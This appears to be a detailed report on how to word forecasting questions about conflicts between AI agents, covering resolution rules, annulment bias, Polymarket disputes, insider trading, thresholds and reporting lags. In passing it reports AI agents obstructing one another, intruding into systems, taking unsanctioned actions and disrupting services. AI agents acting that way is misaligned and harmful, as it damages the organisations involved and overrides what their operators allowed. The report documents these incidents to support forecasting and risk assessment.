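When a question names a source, administrators have to decide whether people were forecasting what the source would report or what would actually happen. Under Metaculus's checklist for moderators, a question tracks the "true answer" unless its author stresses otherwise. A question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is about the organization, but a question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA is about the climate, so administrators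 would look for an equivalent source if NASA's data became unusable. A question about what the AI Incident Database will list therefore needs a sentence such as "This question tracks the AI Incident Database, regardless of what other sources report." Otherwise, an administrator could reasonably ignore a bad entry and look for the facts elsewhere, even though people were forecasting what the database would list.

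The checklist also warns against criteria that depend on someone using particular words. One of its bad examples is a question about when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. People under pressure to make a statement choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about whether the words count. The question "Will a company admit that its AI agent attacked another company's agent?" has this fault. OpenAI was fairly plain about the Hugging Face intrusion, but another company might say that its agent had "interacted unexpectedly with a partner's systems". It is safer to require a statement that the company's system took the action, and to define in the criteria which actions count as an attack.

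Administrators sometimes clarify a question while it is open. Metaculus considers this most appropriate when the criteria contradict each other, or when the question opened recently and forecasters can still adjust easily. It also allows a clarification that fills a gap without changing the question's meaning much. People who complain after a question has closed need stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem earlier, so forecasters benefit from asking about a gap as soon as they spot it.

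Metaculus can also re-resolve a question if the first outcome was wrong given the information available at the time. Suppose an administrator had read ESET's announcement of PromptLock in August 2025 and resolved Yes on whether criminals were using AI-powered ransomware. The policy would cover that mistake because ESET had called the program a proof of concept, but it doesn't clearly cover information that came out later, such as the news that university researchers had written the program. A writer who wants late news to change the outcome should say so in the criteria. Some election questions do this by resolving on the first call and allowing a correction after the final count.

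The limit of about 15 minutes of staff effort is a serious obstacle for questions about AI agents. The two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion published on August 26 total 128 pages. Even for easier questions, which had already passed a filter meant to remove anything difficult to resolve, the expert whom Bosse and colleagues hired needed 13 minutes on average with AI assistance, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest.

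For questions that might be in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can make an exception and appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group that decides which outcome best fits the criteria. A council suits a question about conflict between agents because its members can spend a day on the evidence and may know how to read it. But many qualified people work for AI developers or have contracts with them, so a writer who proposes a council should ask its members to disclose such ties. A council can weigh public evidence better than a busy administrator, but it can't add to that evidence or see private logs.

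### Questions that end without a score

Since April 2023, Metaculus has resolved questions as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear and as Annulled when the question doesn't fit the facts. Older questions of both kinds appear as Ambiguous.

In one of those, Metaculus asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had introduced one before the question opened. Because the question was about the first such feature, it had no sensible answer, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous. The problem was the unwritten assumption that the event had not happened yet, rather than any written clause.

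A question about the "first" conflict between AI agents runs the same risk, because the undisclosed behavior that inspired Anthropic's experiment with rival agents may already have been the first. Asking whether a conflict will occur between two stated dates avoids the problem.

Metaculus accepts that a high standard of proof makes No more likely, as long as the criteria provide a clear way to reach each answer. But it may annul a question that has no realistic way to resolve No, such as "Will one company's AI agent secretly sabotage another's in 2027?" A confession could establish a Yes, but nobody could show that no secret sabotage had taken place. The question writer can fix this by stating that the question resolves No unless evidence that meets the standard is public by a certain date.

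### Annulment rates and automatic resolvers

Bosse and colleagues had their system write 14,073 draft questions in the fall of 2025. It kept the best 1,499 and resolved them in January 2026. They estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% for the whole set, based on the three faulty questions in their hand-checked sample. That is about half the rate on Metaculus.

The estimate doesn't show that software writes better questions than people do, because its 95% interval, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate of about 8%. The system's questions also covered less than three months, while many on Metaculus run for years and have more time to go wrong.

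The automatic resolver used three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look up each answer. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion. The expert found four errors in the sample of 100, and Bosse and colleagues estimated the overall error rate at 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. In two of the errors the resolver mixed up Yes and No, and the other two were questions it answered but should have annulled.

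The resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, whereas an annulment rate of 3.9% implies about 58. The three Gemini agents would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question asked whether a US government website would list certain road safety grants within a set period. Gemini answered it after finding a "last updated" date within that period on the current page. Opus either noted that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates.

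Newer models are probably more careful, but they still won't have access to two companies' private logs. A resolver that tends to guess rather than annul is especially risky when the evidence is thin, as it usually is after a clash between agents. Software could still usefully collect reports and note which parts of the definition each one supports before a person makes the final decision.

### How selective annulment distorts a forecast

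When a platform annuls a question, nobody gains or loses points. Annulment still distorts forecasts if it occurs more often when the event happened than when it didn't. This is likely with conflicts between AI agents, because a real conflict produces contradictory statements and missing logs, while a year without one leaves little to dispute.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 40% chance that the question ends unscored, and if it doesn't, the chance is only 2%. In 100 such questions, the event happens 30 times, so 18 questions resolve Yes and 12 go unscored. It doesn't happen the other 70 times, so 68.6 resolve No and 1.4 go unscored. Of the 86.6 scored questions, 18 resolve Yes, or 20.8%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% will therefore get the best score by submitting 21%. Submitting 30% lowers the score by about three points per scored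 question on average under Metaculus's logarithmic rule.

In general, if the event has probability *p*, and a share *a* of events and *b* of non-events end unscored, the best forecast to submit is

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

If *a* and *b* are equal, *q* equals *p*, so a platform could annul half its questions at random without distorting the forecasts. Distortion arises when the two rates differ. If the question can't resolve No, *b* is 1 and the best forecast is 100%, however unlikely the event. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can submit 99% without risking a worse score, which is why Metaculus calls the incentives of such questions bad.

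A reader can't work back from a forecast of 21% to 30% without knowing both rates, and nobody knows them for a type of question with no history. The writer could avoid annulment by having every unproved case resolve No. The best forecast in this example would then be 18%, which is even further from 30%, but it would have a definite meaning, the chance that the event happens and public evidence proves it. Resolving unproved cases as No is probably the better choice for conflicts between agents, as long as the headline asks about a "publicly documented" conflict.

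### When traders have money at stake

Some prediction markets, such as Kalshi, decide the outcome themselves. Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, leaves disputes to a system called UMA. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit ($750 in a case described by Cryptonewz, 2025). If nobody challenges the proposal in time, it stands. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's tokens, and those with more tokens get more votes. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

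Disputes are rare but can involve a lot of money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, about 0.4%. Traders had exchanged $972 million on the disputed events.

In the best-known dispute, Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025, and trading passed $200 million. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that he wore no tie and that the pieces didn't match. The UMA token holders chose No, and the losing traders accused them of bias and of holding too much power, though UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. Everyone could see what Zelensky was wearing but disagreed about whether it was a suit, so Metaculus would probably have annulled the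 question. Words like "attack" or "agent" could cause the same argument if a question leaves them undefined.

Polymarket had a similar problem with a market about its own US platform. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders disagreed about whether the platform had gone "live" when it quietly opened to a few testers.

A market operator can also admit a mistake but refuse to correct it. In March 2025, a $7 million Polymarket market on a deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved Yes before anyone had confirmed a deal. According to Cryptonewz, Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon but said that this wasn't a "market failure" and gave no refunds. Metaculus can take back points more easily than a market operator can recover money that traders have withdrawn.

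The dispute most relevant to AI agents was about a disclosure date. Strategy, which holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, 2026, but disclosed the sale only after May 31. Polymarket had a market on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that the $175 million market resolved No after Polymarket posted a late clarification, while versions with later deadlines resolved Yes. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that two traders sued on July 3 for breach of contract and deceptive practices. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, they argue that the clarification turned a question about a sale into one about public confirmation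 of a sale.

The traders have a good point, since the timing of a clarification matters most when it changes who wins. Nearly every question about AI agents will have the same gap between event and disclosure, because companies learn of incidents before the public does. Setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence would have prevented this dispute.

But better wording may not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, and asked which would lead to a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that most disputes come from events and conflicting reports rather than unclear rules. That may go too far, because "suit" was always undefined, but nobody could tell that it would matter until Zelensky wore that jacket. The result is a good reason to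 test a draft on real cases, which can expose a vague word that seems clear when read alone.

Models did better once a dispute had begun. The best one agreed with the token holders in 89.58% of 259 resolved disputes, but the token holders may have been wrong in some of them. Wen and colleagues relied on instructing the models not to use information published after each vote, so some models may have found the answer online.

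The forecasting column *Mantic Monday* reports that traders use the rude word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality. A Metaculus forecaster in the same position loses points rather than money, but is just as likely to stop trusting the questions.

### The Moltbook lawsuit

In early 2026, Polymarket opened a market on whether an AI agent from Moltbook, the social site for agents, would sue a human by February 28. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists 1,372 traders and $663,000 in volume.

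The rules were long and careful, but they made it very easy to produce a Yes. The lawsuit only had to be filed in a US court, and it counted even if the court dismissed it immediately. A person could file it on the agent's behalf. One clause excluded humans posing as AIs by requiring court records or credible reporting to confirm that the plaintiff was a non-human system, but the rules didn't require the AI to have decided to sue.

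Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reports that some traders pointed out that a filing alone might be enough for a Yes, and that the price rose from 19% to 45% in a day. Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026) reported on February 1 that the price had once touched 100%. By the next day, Artificial Lawyer had received what appeared to be a lawsuit by an agent, which its article *Moltbook* (2026) called a stunt because an agent has no legal standing to sue. The last trades on Struct priced Yes at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

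Artificial Lawyer doesn't identify the person behind the filing, who may have wanted only attention. But filing could also have been profitable, since $1,000 of Yes shares bought at 19 cents each would have paid about $5,260 if the market resolved Yes. The price of such a market partly reflects how likely someone is to file a case in court, and it is very weak evidence of what AI agents choose to do.

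### Staging a clash between agents

One person can arrange a conflict between agents even more easily than a lawsuit, by putting two agents in charge of the same calendar and telling one to keep Fridays free and the other to fill every empty day. The agents will soon be deleting each other's entries. This meets the working test for conflict because the agents have separate instructions, undo each other's work and respond to each other. It also meets the test for autonomy because nobody approves the individual deletions.

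This would probably cost a few dollars at most. One person owning both agents wouldn't look odd either, since the average owner on Moltbook had about 88 agents, based on figures in Tech Policy Press.

A strict standard of proof does little to prevent staged conflicts from counting. The quickest way to meet it is for the deployer to admit what happened and provide logs. A company whose agent has done damage may resist doing so, but someone who staged a clash will happily publish everything, so real conflicts are harder to prove than staged ones. Excluding contests that every deployer agreed to beforehand rules out the calendar trick, but two friends could get around this by pretending to be strangers.

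Requiring serious harm prevents a staged squabble over a calendar from counting, but it also means that anyone trying to force a Yes would have to do serious harm. Metaculus asks question writers to imagine that the stakes were high enough for somebody to interfere in the real world to change the outcome. If the interference would have to be illegal or harmful, Metaculus will usually reject the question, though its elected volunteer moderators can make an exception where the forecast is clearly of wide public interest.

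Most worthwhile questions about conflict between agents need that exception, and there is a fair case for granting it. Insurers and regulators can use the forecasts, and Metaculus awards only points and occasional tournament prizes, so a forecaster would gain little by breaking into a company. The case is weaker for a question that names a victim. "Will an AI agent disable a hospital's booking system in 2027?" creates a reason to attack a hospital, and naming a specific hospital also gives the attacker a target. Another site can also copy a question's wording and let people bet real money on it.

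### Tampering with the source

Faking the evidence may be easier than staging the event. An early security hole in Moltbook let people post as any agent, which would have ruined a question that resolved on what the agents posted. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argues more generally that current prediction markets distort the information they are supposed to reveal.

Incident databases are harder to game because editors or software screen reports before adding them. But the AI Incident Database accepts allegations from a single adequate source, so its editors could follow the rules in good faith and still admit a convincing hoax about two companies' agents. A few planted news stories might be enough to create an entry in the OECD's automated monitor.

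A question is easiest to game when it depends on what one website shows at one moment. If the question resolves at noon on April 1, a false entry only has to stay up for a few minutes around noon. A second check a week later helps a lot, though it delays resolution by a week. The entry then counts only if it appears both times and the publisher has not withdrawn it. Asking what happened in the world is safer still, because the resolver can compare several sources and ignore one that looks wrong.

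### What insiders know

Employees of AI companies can know the answer to a question before the public does. Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 espionage campaign two months after detecting it, and in that time some of its staff could have answered a question on whether a developer would report such a campaign in 2025. OpenAI's staff had a similar advantage in 2026, because the company published its account of the obstruction among its agents 36 days after admitting that the agents were its own.

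At least one OpenAI employee has already used inside knowledge this way. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an internal message in which Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI has not said what the trades were about.

Kalshi has punished insiders from other fields. It found that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended the editor for two years and fined him $20,000, and that his employer then fired him. Kalshi also suspended Mark Moran, a US Senate candidate who had traded on his own campaign. Moran responded with a $15 million lawsuit. *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*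 (Curcio, 2026) reports that Kalshi asked a court on November 30 to dismiss the suit.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders as a source of "signal". Including an engineer's private knowledge makes a forecast more accurate, which helps an insurer that wants to know how often agents will clash. But other forecasters will lose interest if they keep losing to people who have read the logs. More seriously, an insider can affect the result as well as predict it. A manager who had bet on No could hold back an incident report until the deadline for evidence had passed, and to outsiders this would look like an ordinary delay.

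Question writers can't stop employees from betting on other sites. They can keep the people who decide the outcome from having a stake in it, and they can make staging and tampering less rewarding. These clauses would suit a question about conflicts in 2027 with an evidence deadline of March 31, 2028:

> An episode does not count if one person, or several people working together, arranged for the two systems to oppose each other. The episode must have affected at least one named organization that had no part in arranging it. The resolver will ignore any report or entry that its publisher has withdrawn as false. The resolver may correct a mistake about evidence that was public by March 31, 2028, but will not change the outcome because of later evidence. Nobody who helps decide the outcome may forecast on this question or trade on a similar one elsewhere.

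The first sentence excludes Anthropic's experiment with rival agents, because the researchers wrote the contradictory orders, but not hackerbot-claw's attack on the Claude reviewer, because whoever ran the attacker had no control over the reviewer. The second sentence excludes the two friends and their calendar, even if the resolver never learns that they know each other. The obstruction among OpenAI's agents qualifies under both, since nobody arranged it and the agents were fighting over an intrusion into Hugging Face.

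Someone could still stage a clash that harms a real business that knew nothing about the plan. A clause excluding all deliberate attacks would keep such a clash from counting, but it would also exclude many of the cases people want to forecast. The writer can at least reduce the incentive by publishing the question on a platform where correct forecasts earn points instead of money.

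## Setting the threshold, the dates and the form of the question

The working test for conflict has no minimum size, so a question meant for insurers or regulators also needs a threshold. Most existing questions on AI incidents use thresholds measured in deaths or dollars, usually far above any damage that a clash between agents is known to have caused.

### Thresholds in existing questions

Metaculus has a question on whether an AI malfunction will cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in 2021 dollars, before 2032. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, the AI system has to behave unexpectedly, and a disaster that somebody ordered or negligently allowed doesn't count. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* generally recommends adjusting for inflation when a question resolves ten or more years ahead. At 3% inflation, an adjusted $1 billion threshold rises to about $1.34 billion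 over ten years.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has a similar threshold but adds deaths and damage together, counting each death as $10 million. An accident that killed 60 people and did $500 million of damage would total $1.1 billion and count on Manifold, but it would fall below both of Metaculus's thresholds. The Manifold question requires a single event that would not have happened without a "sufficiently advanced" AI model, which excludes ordinary software bugs. A disaster still counts if a person told the AI to cause it, as long as the AI did the planning. Most market swings don't count, including brief crashes like the one in 2010. If a year has only borderline cases, the creator will resolve that year as N/A.

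The dollar value that these thresholds imply for one death varies a lot. It is $10 million in the first Metaculus question and $200 million in a companion question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* pairs each thousand deaths with a billion dollars, or $1 million per death. A writer who raises both numbers should check the ratio, because it determines which disasters count.

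A low threshold for damage doesn't help much if the standard for proving motive is very high. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* has the lowest threshold, defining a "serious" incident as one that involves a death, a serious injury or over $100,000 in damage, not counting equipment under test. But for the option about serious incidents due to misaligned agent behavior, the creator wanted unambiguous proof that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally, and one trader predicted that nothing would ever qualify.

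Two Manifold questions cover 2026. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* excludes human misuse and systems that work as designed. The other, on serious damage to a major company, covers harm from an agent that the company's own staff started. Its dollar threshold is ten times as high, but its forecast was only four percentage points lower, perhaps partly because it can also resolve Yes through a bankruptcy or a collapse in the company's market value. Both markets were lightly traded, so the difference in forecasts may not mean much.

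| Question | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI malfunction before 2032 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% in early 2025 |
| Metaculus, the companion question | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 25% in early 2025 |
| Manifold, losses from one AI incident | $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million | On October 30, 2025: 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by 2027, 71% by 2030 |
| Manifold, damage to a major company in 2026 | $1 billion, bankruptcy, or a 50% fall in market value | 21% on April 19, 2026 |
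| Manifold, loss of control in 2026 | $100 million | 25% on May 9, 2026 |
| Manifold, misaligned agent in 2025 | Death, serious injury or $100,000 | 47% on May 24, 2025 |

A question can also have no numerical threshold. Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, which stood at 40% on October 30, 2025, resolves to whatever the Forbes columnist who made the prediction later says about it. That makes it easy to resolve, but traders are forecasting one columnist's opinion.

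### Losses that are hard to price

A billion-dollar threshold is almost useless in questions about clashes between agents. Even Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million wouldn't reach it, and public accounts of the 2026 clashes mostly describe stolen credentials, deleted files and lost working time.

The $100,000 threshold is more realistic, but it can still exclude cases that people care about. In the invented milk dispute, if each of the forty shops lost $1,000 in sales, the total would be only $40,000, and less if customers came back for their milk the next day. The resolver would also depend on the companies' own estimates, which may or may not include staff time, so the criteria should list the costs that count. They should also exclude changes in share prices. When the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular, technology shares lost about $1 trillion, and a reader of *Probability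 of AI caused disaster* reasonably asked whether that counted as damage.

Measuring the disruption directly often works better. Manifold's 2025 question has a separate category for cybersecurity incidents, which covers revealing sensitive data, giving access to protected systems or deleting important data from a live system. That category describes the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it has no minimum size, so a single leaked record might qualify.

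Hours of outage are easy to check for a public service, because customers notice and many companies publish status pages. They are harder to check for internal systems. When OpenAI's agents knocked its package store offline in early July 2026, outsiders learned of it only later. The criteria also need a rule for partial outages.

A writer can compare a threshold for locked accounts with the number that banks already freeze. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question on whether AI systems will cut off at least 1% of a country's population from their money for a year. According to the question's background, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. If each account had a different owner, that would be about 1.2% of the population, so the one-year requirement is important for excluding shorter freezes on this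 scale.

A published official report can also serve as a threshold. It should be published because the reports that developers must make by law are mostly confidential. Such a report shows that officials took an episode seriously, but the episode may not have done much harm. The UK's AI Security Institute published its report on unsanctioned actions by agents even though it had found no resulting real-world harm.

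MIT's incident tracker uses language models to rate the severity of incidents across ten types of harm. The pilot study that compared these ratings with human judgment used only two experts and ten incidents, so the ratings may not be reliable enough to set a question's threshold.

A threshold for clashes between agents could combine several measures:

> The conflict must meet at least one of these conditions: (a) it made a service offered to the public unavailable to at least half of its users for four hours; (b) it locked or took over accounts belonging to at least 100 people or organizations; (c) it deleted or changed data that the owner could not restore within 24 hours; (d) it caused at least $100,000, in 2026 US dollars, in repair costs, refunds and lost sales; or (e) a government body published a report on it. Changes in share prices do not count.

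The numbers are a matter of judgment. Route (b) counts owners because one person can run a hundred bots. The easiest route to Yes will matter most, and that is probably (c), since losing one unimportant file would satisfy it. A writer interested only in major incidents should drop (c) or require a minimum amount of lost data.

### Making the question informative

A badly chosen threshold makes the answer obvious. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of asking whether global investment in AI research would be below $100 trillion in 2020, when a threshold between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been interesting.

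But uncertainty alone doesn't make a question useful. Bosse and colleagues tell their question-checking program that a coin flip makes a bad question, because research can't improve the forecast. Ideally, the answer should also change people's beliefs about something larger.

Researchers call this the value of information. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability *p* as

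*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. Suppose a smaller question has probability *q* of resolving Yes, and that the probability of the larger event becomes *p*₁ after a Yes and *p*₀ after a No. The value of the smaller question is the average fall in uncertainty:

*H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

Suppose a retailer thinks its purchasing agent has a 20% chance of getting into a costly conflict before 2030. A question about conflicts at other companies next year has a 25% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes would raise the retailer's estimate to 50%, and a No would lower it to 10%. On average, the answer would reduce the retailer's uncertainty by 0.12 bits, or about 17%.

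Now suppose the threshold is so high that a Yes has a 1% chance but would raise the estimate to 90%. The question's value falls to 0.017 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be No, which would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19.3%.

McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, used this measure to test a way of finding better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would considerably change that estimate. The interviews produced a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how an event would change the chance of extinction. The researchers also turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions.

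Up to eight superforecasters rated 13 of these interview questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, on AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, would remove 6.34% of the raters' uncertainty about extinction on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

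The platforms weren't trying to find good indicators of extinction, so the comparison favors the interviews. The sample was also tiny, and some raters initially gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their other forecasts. Still, the approach makes sense, and a writer can easily copy it by asking a few insurers or purchasing managers what developments next year would change how much authority they give AI agents.

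Choosing the right larger question first is important because a forecasting question's value depends on it. The superforecasters rated a question about AI systems buying goods autonomously as almost worthless for predicting extinction, at 0.02%, but an insurer that covers purchasing agents would probably find it much more useful.

Small differences in wording can also matter. Dai and colleagues had language models write questions whose answers might change the odds on Polymarket. Among pairs of very similar questions with numerical thresholds, 84% used different numbers and 24% resolved differently. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market on the jewels' return moved considerably when police arrested two suspects, but hardly at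 all when charges followed four days later.

A strict standard of proof has the same drawback. If a question about a clash between agents requires a court finding or two technical reports, most people may have changed their minds long before it resolves.

### Choosing the form

A yes-or-no question works best if the event will probably happen once or not at all. If several events are likely, the answer is almost certainly Yes, so asking for a count is more informative. A count requires a rule for deciding what counts as a separate conflict. The hackerbot-claw campaign, for example, could be one conflict or several. Metaculus advises leaving the range open-ended if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall outside it.

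A date question, such as "When will one company's agent first disable another's?", suits an event that people expect to happen eventually. The criteria should state whether the answer is the date of the event or of its disclosure. They should also specify the first event after a stated date, because an earlier one may have gone unreported.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains how the platform links two yes-or-no questions, a parent (the condition) and a child (the outcome). In its example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast for the parent's actual outcome and annuls the other. Metaculus says it has since added a version in which the child's answer can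 be a number or a date.

For AI agents, the parent question could be whether a large retailer lets its purchasing agent place orders without human approval before 2028, and the child question whether a retailer suffers a documented conflict in 2028. A difference between the two forecasts for the child would not prove that removing approval causes conflicts, since wider use of agents could lead to both. The parent should also have a reasonable chance of resolving either way. If it has only a 2% chance of resolving Yes, forecasters have little reason to work on the Yes branch, which Metaculus will probably annul.

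A group of questions at rising thresholds is useful when the size of the event matters as much as whether it happens. The two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions together imply a 55% chance of a disaster that passes the lower threshold but not the higher one. Either question alone wouldn't show whether forecasters expected a plane crash or something far worse. A group also helps when the writer doesn't know where to set the threshold, because at least one question will probably be hard to predict.

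The forecasts in a group can contradict each other. Manifold traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Metaculus's question groups allow this too, because each question is independent. A multiple-choice question on Metaculus prevents it by making the probabilities add up to 100%. The options could be that the longest outage caused by a conflict lasts under four hours, four hours to a day, or more than a day, or that there is no conflict.

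### How long to wait for evidence

Suppose conflicts occur independently at a steady average rate *r*. The chance of at least one in a period *t* is then 1 − exp(−*rt*). At three a year, a six-month window would contain 1.5 conflicts on average, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. If only 40% of conflicts are on record by the resolution date, the average number on record is 0.6, and the chance that the question resolves Yes falls to 45%.

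A gap between the end of the event window and the resolution date recovers some of these cases. Suppose that every conflict eventually becomes public, and that the reporting lag follows an exponential distribution with average *m*, so that the same share of the remaining unreported conflicts emerges each month. If the event window has length *T* and the gap has length *G*, the share still unreported at resolution is

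(*m*/*T*) × [1 − exp(−*T*/*m*)] × exp(−*G*/*m*)

An average lag of 5.3 months gives the 40% in the example. That lag is plausible because about 39% of the dated incidents in Atherton's summer 2026 list were at least four months old when they reached the AI Incident Database. The table shows how a gap changes the results for the six-month window.

| Gap after the event window | Share of conflicts on record | Chance of a Yes |
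|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45% |
| 3 months | 66% | 63% |
| 6 months | 81% | 70% |
| 12 months | 94% | 75% |

The first three months of the gap add 18 percentage points to the share of conflicts caught, while extending it from six months to twelve adds five. A question with a year-long event window would catch about 77% of conflicts with a three-month gap and about 87% with a six-month gap. Three months is reasonable if people need a quick answer, and six is better if they can wait.

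A longer gap before resolution doesn't help the resolver count conflicts that never become public. If 30% of conflicts stay secret forever, the chance of a Yes in the six-month example can't rise above 65%.

Manifold's question on loss of control requires the incident to happen in 2026 and to be publicly documented by December 31, 2026, which leaves no gap between the two deadlines. A company could therefore affect the outcome by keeping a December incident quiet for a few weeks. In the instructions for their program, Bosse and colleagues count a high risk of such late information as a fault.

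The writer also has to choose when forecasting closes. For an event that may or may not happen, Metaculus recommends closing shortly before the resolution date. If that date is long after the event window ends, the last forecasts will mostly be about disclosures. A writer who doesn't want those forecasts can close the question when the event window ends.

### Estimating a rate from few cases

If there are no past cases, the same formula still gives a rough upper limit on the rate. The chance of no conflicts in *t* years is exp(−*rt*), which falls below 5% when *rt* is more than about 3. Two years without a conflict would make a rate above 1.5 a year unlikely. A common rule for a single estimate is to add 0.5 to the number of conflicts and divide by the number of years.

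The number of conflicts between AI agents in 2025 and 2026 could be zero, one or two, depending on whether the definition includes hackerbot-claw's attack on the Claude reviewer and the obstruction among OpenAI's agents. The rule gives rates of 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 conflicts a year for these counts, so the chance of at least one conflict in the next year is 22% if neither case counts, 53% if one does and 71% if both do.

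Even if everyone agreed that exactly one conflict had occurred in two years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.01 to 2.8 a year. That range corresponds to a chance of about 1% to 94% that at least one conflict occurs in the next year.

A forecaster can also start from a broader category. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 had 11 incidents in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, or about 44 a year. If 5% of these involved a qualifying conflict, there would be 2.2 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year would be 89%. If 1% did, the chance would be 36%. The share that qualifies is still a guess, but other forecasters can see it and dispute it.

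A rate based on public reports already leaves out conflicts that nobody disclosed, so a forecaster shouldn't lower it again to account for them. The count for recent months may be too low, because some conflicts from those months have not been reported yet.

The steady-rate assumption is doubtful when people are adopting agents quickly. The background to Manifold's loss-of-control question lists 149 documented AI incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, and Globaia counts 362 for 2025. That is about 55% growth a year, though some of it comes from better reporting. If conflicts between agents grew at that rate and averaged 0.75 a year over 2025 and 2026, the expected number in 2027 would be about 1.4. The chance of at least one would be 76%, rather than the 53% from a steady rate.

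Manifold's traders don't seem to have expected such growth in billion-dollar incidents. Their October 2025 forecasts imply an 18% chance of one in 2026, 27% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 17% in 2029 and 24% in 2030, each assuming that none had happened earlier.

Conflicts may also come in clusters, because many companies use the same few models and a faulty update could affect them all at once. If conflicts always came in threes, an average of 1.5 conflicts per six months would mean an average of half a cluster, and the chance of at least one conflict would be 39% instead of 78%. The rate can also fall, since developers sometimes train bad behavior out of the next model. A series of one-year questions is therefore usually better than one five-year question, because forecasters can revise the rate each time.

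## Three questions written out and tested on past cases

The question "Will there be an AI-versus-AI incident before 2028?" leaves five facts undefined, and no single rewrite suits everyone who might ask it. An insurer wants to know about losses, a researcher may prefer a count that anyone can repeat, and a regulator may want to know whether agents have started working against other systems at all. The three drafts below are new, and no platform has used them.

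Metaculus's checklist discourages making one question depend on another, because readers then miss terms that affect the outcome. The drafts therefore repeat their definitions instead of sharing them. On Metaculus, each draft would also need about 100 words of background.

### The loss question

> Headline: Will a publicly documented conflict between two organizations' AI agents in 2027 cause at least $100,000 in losses?
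>
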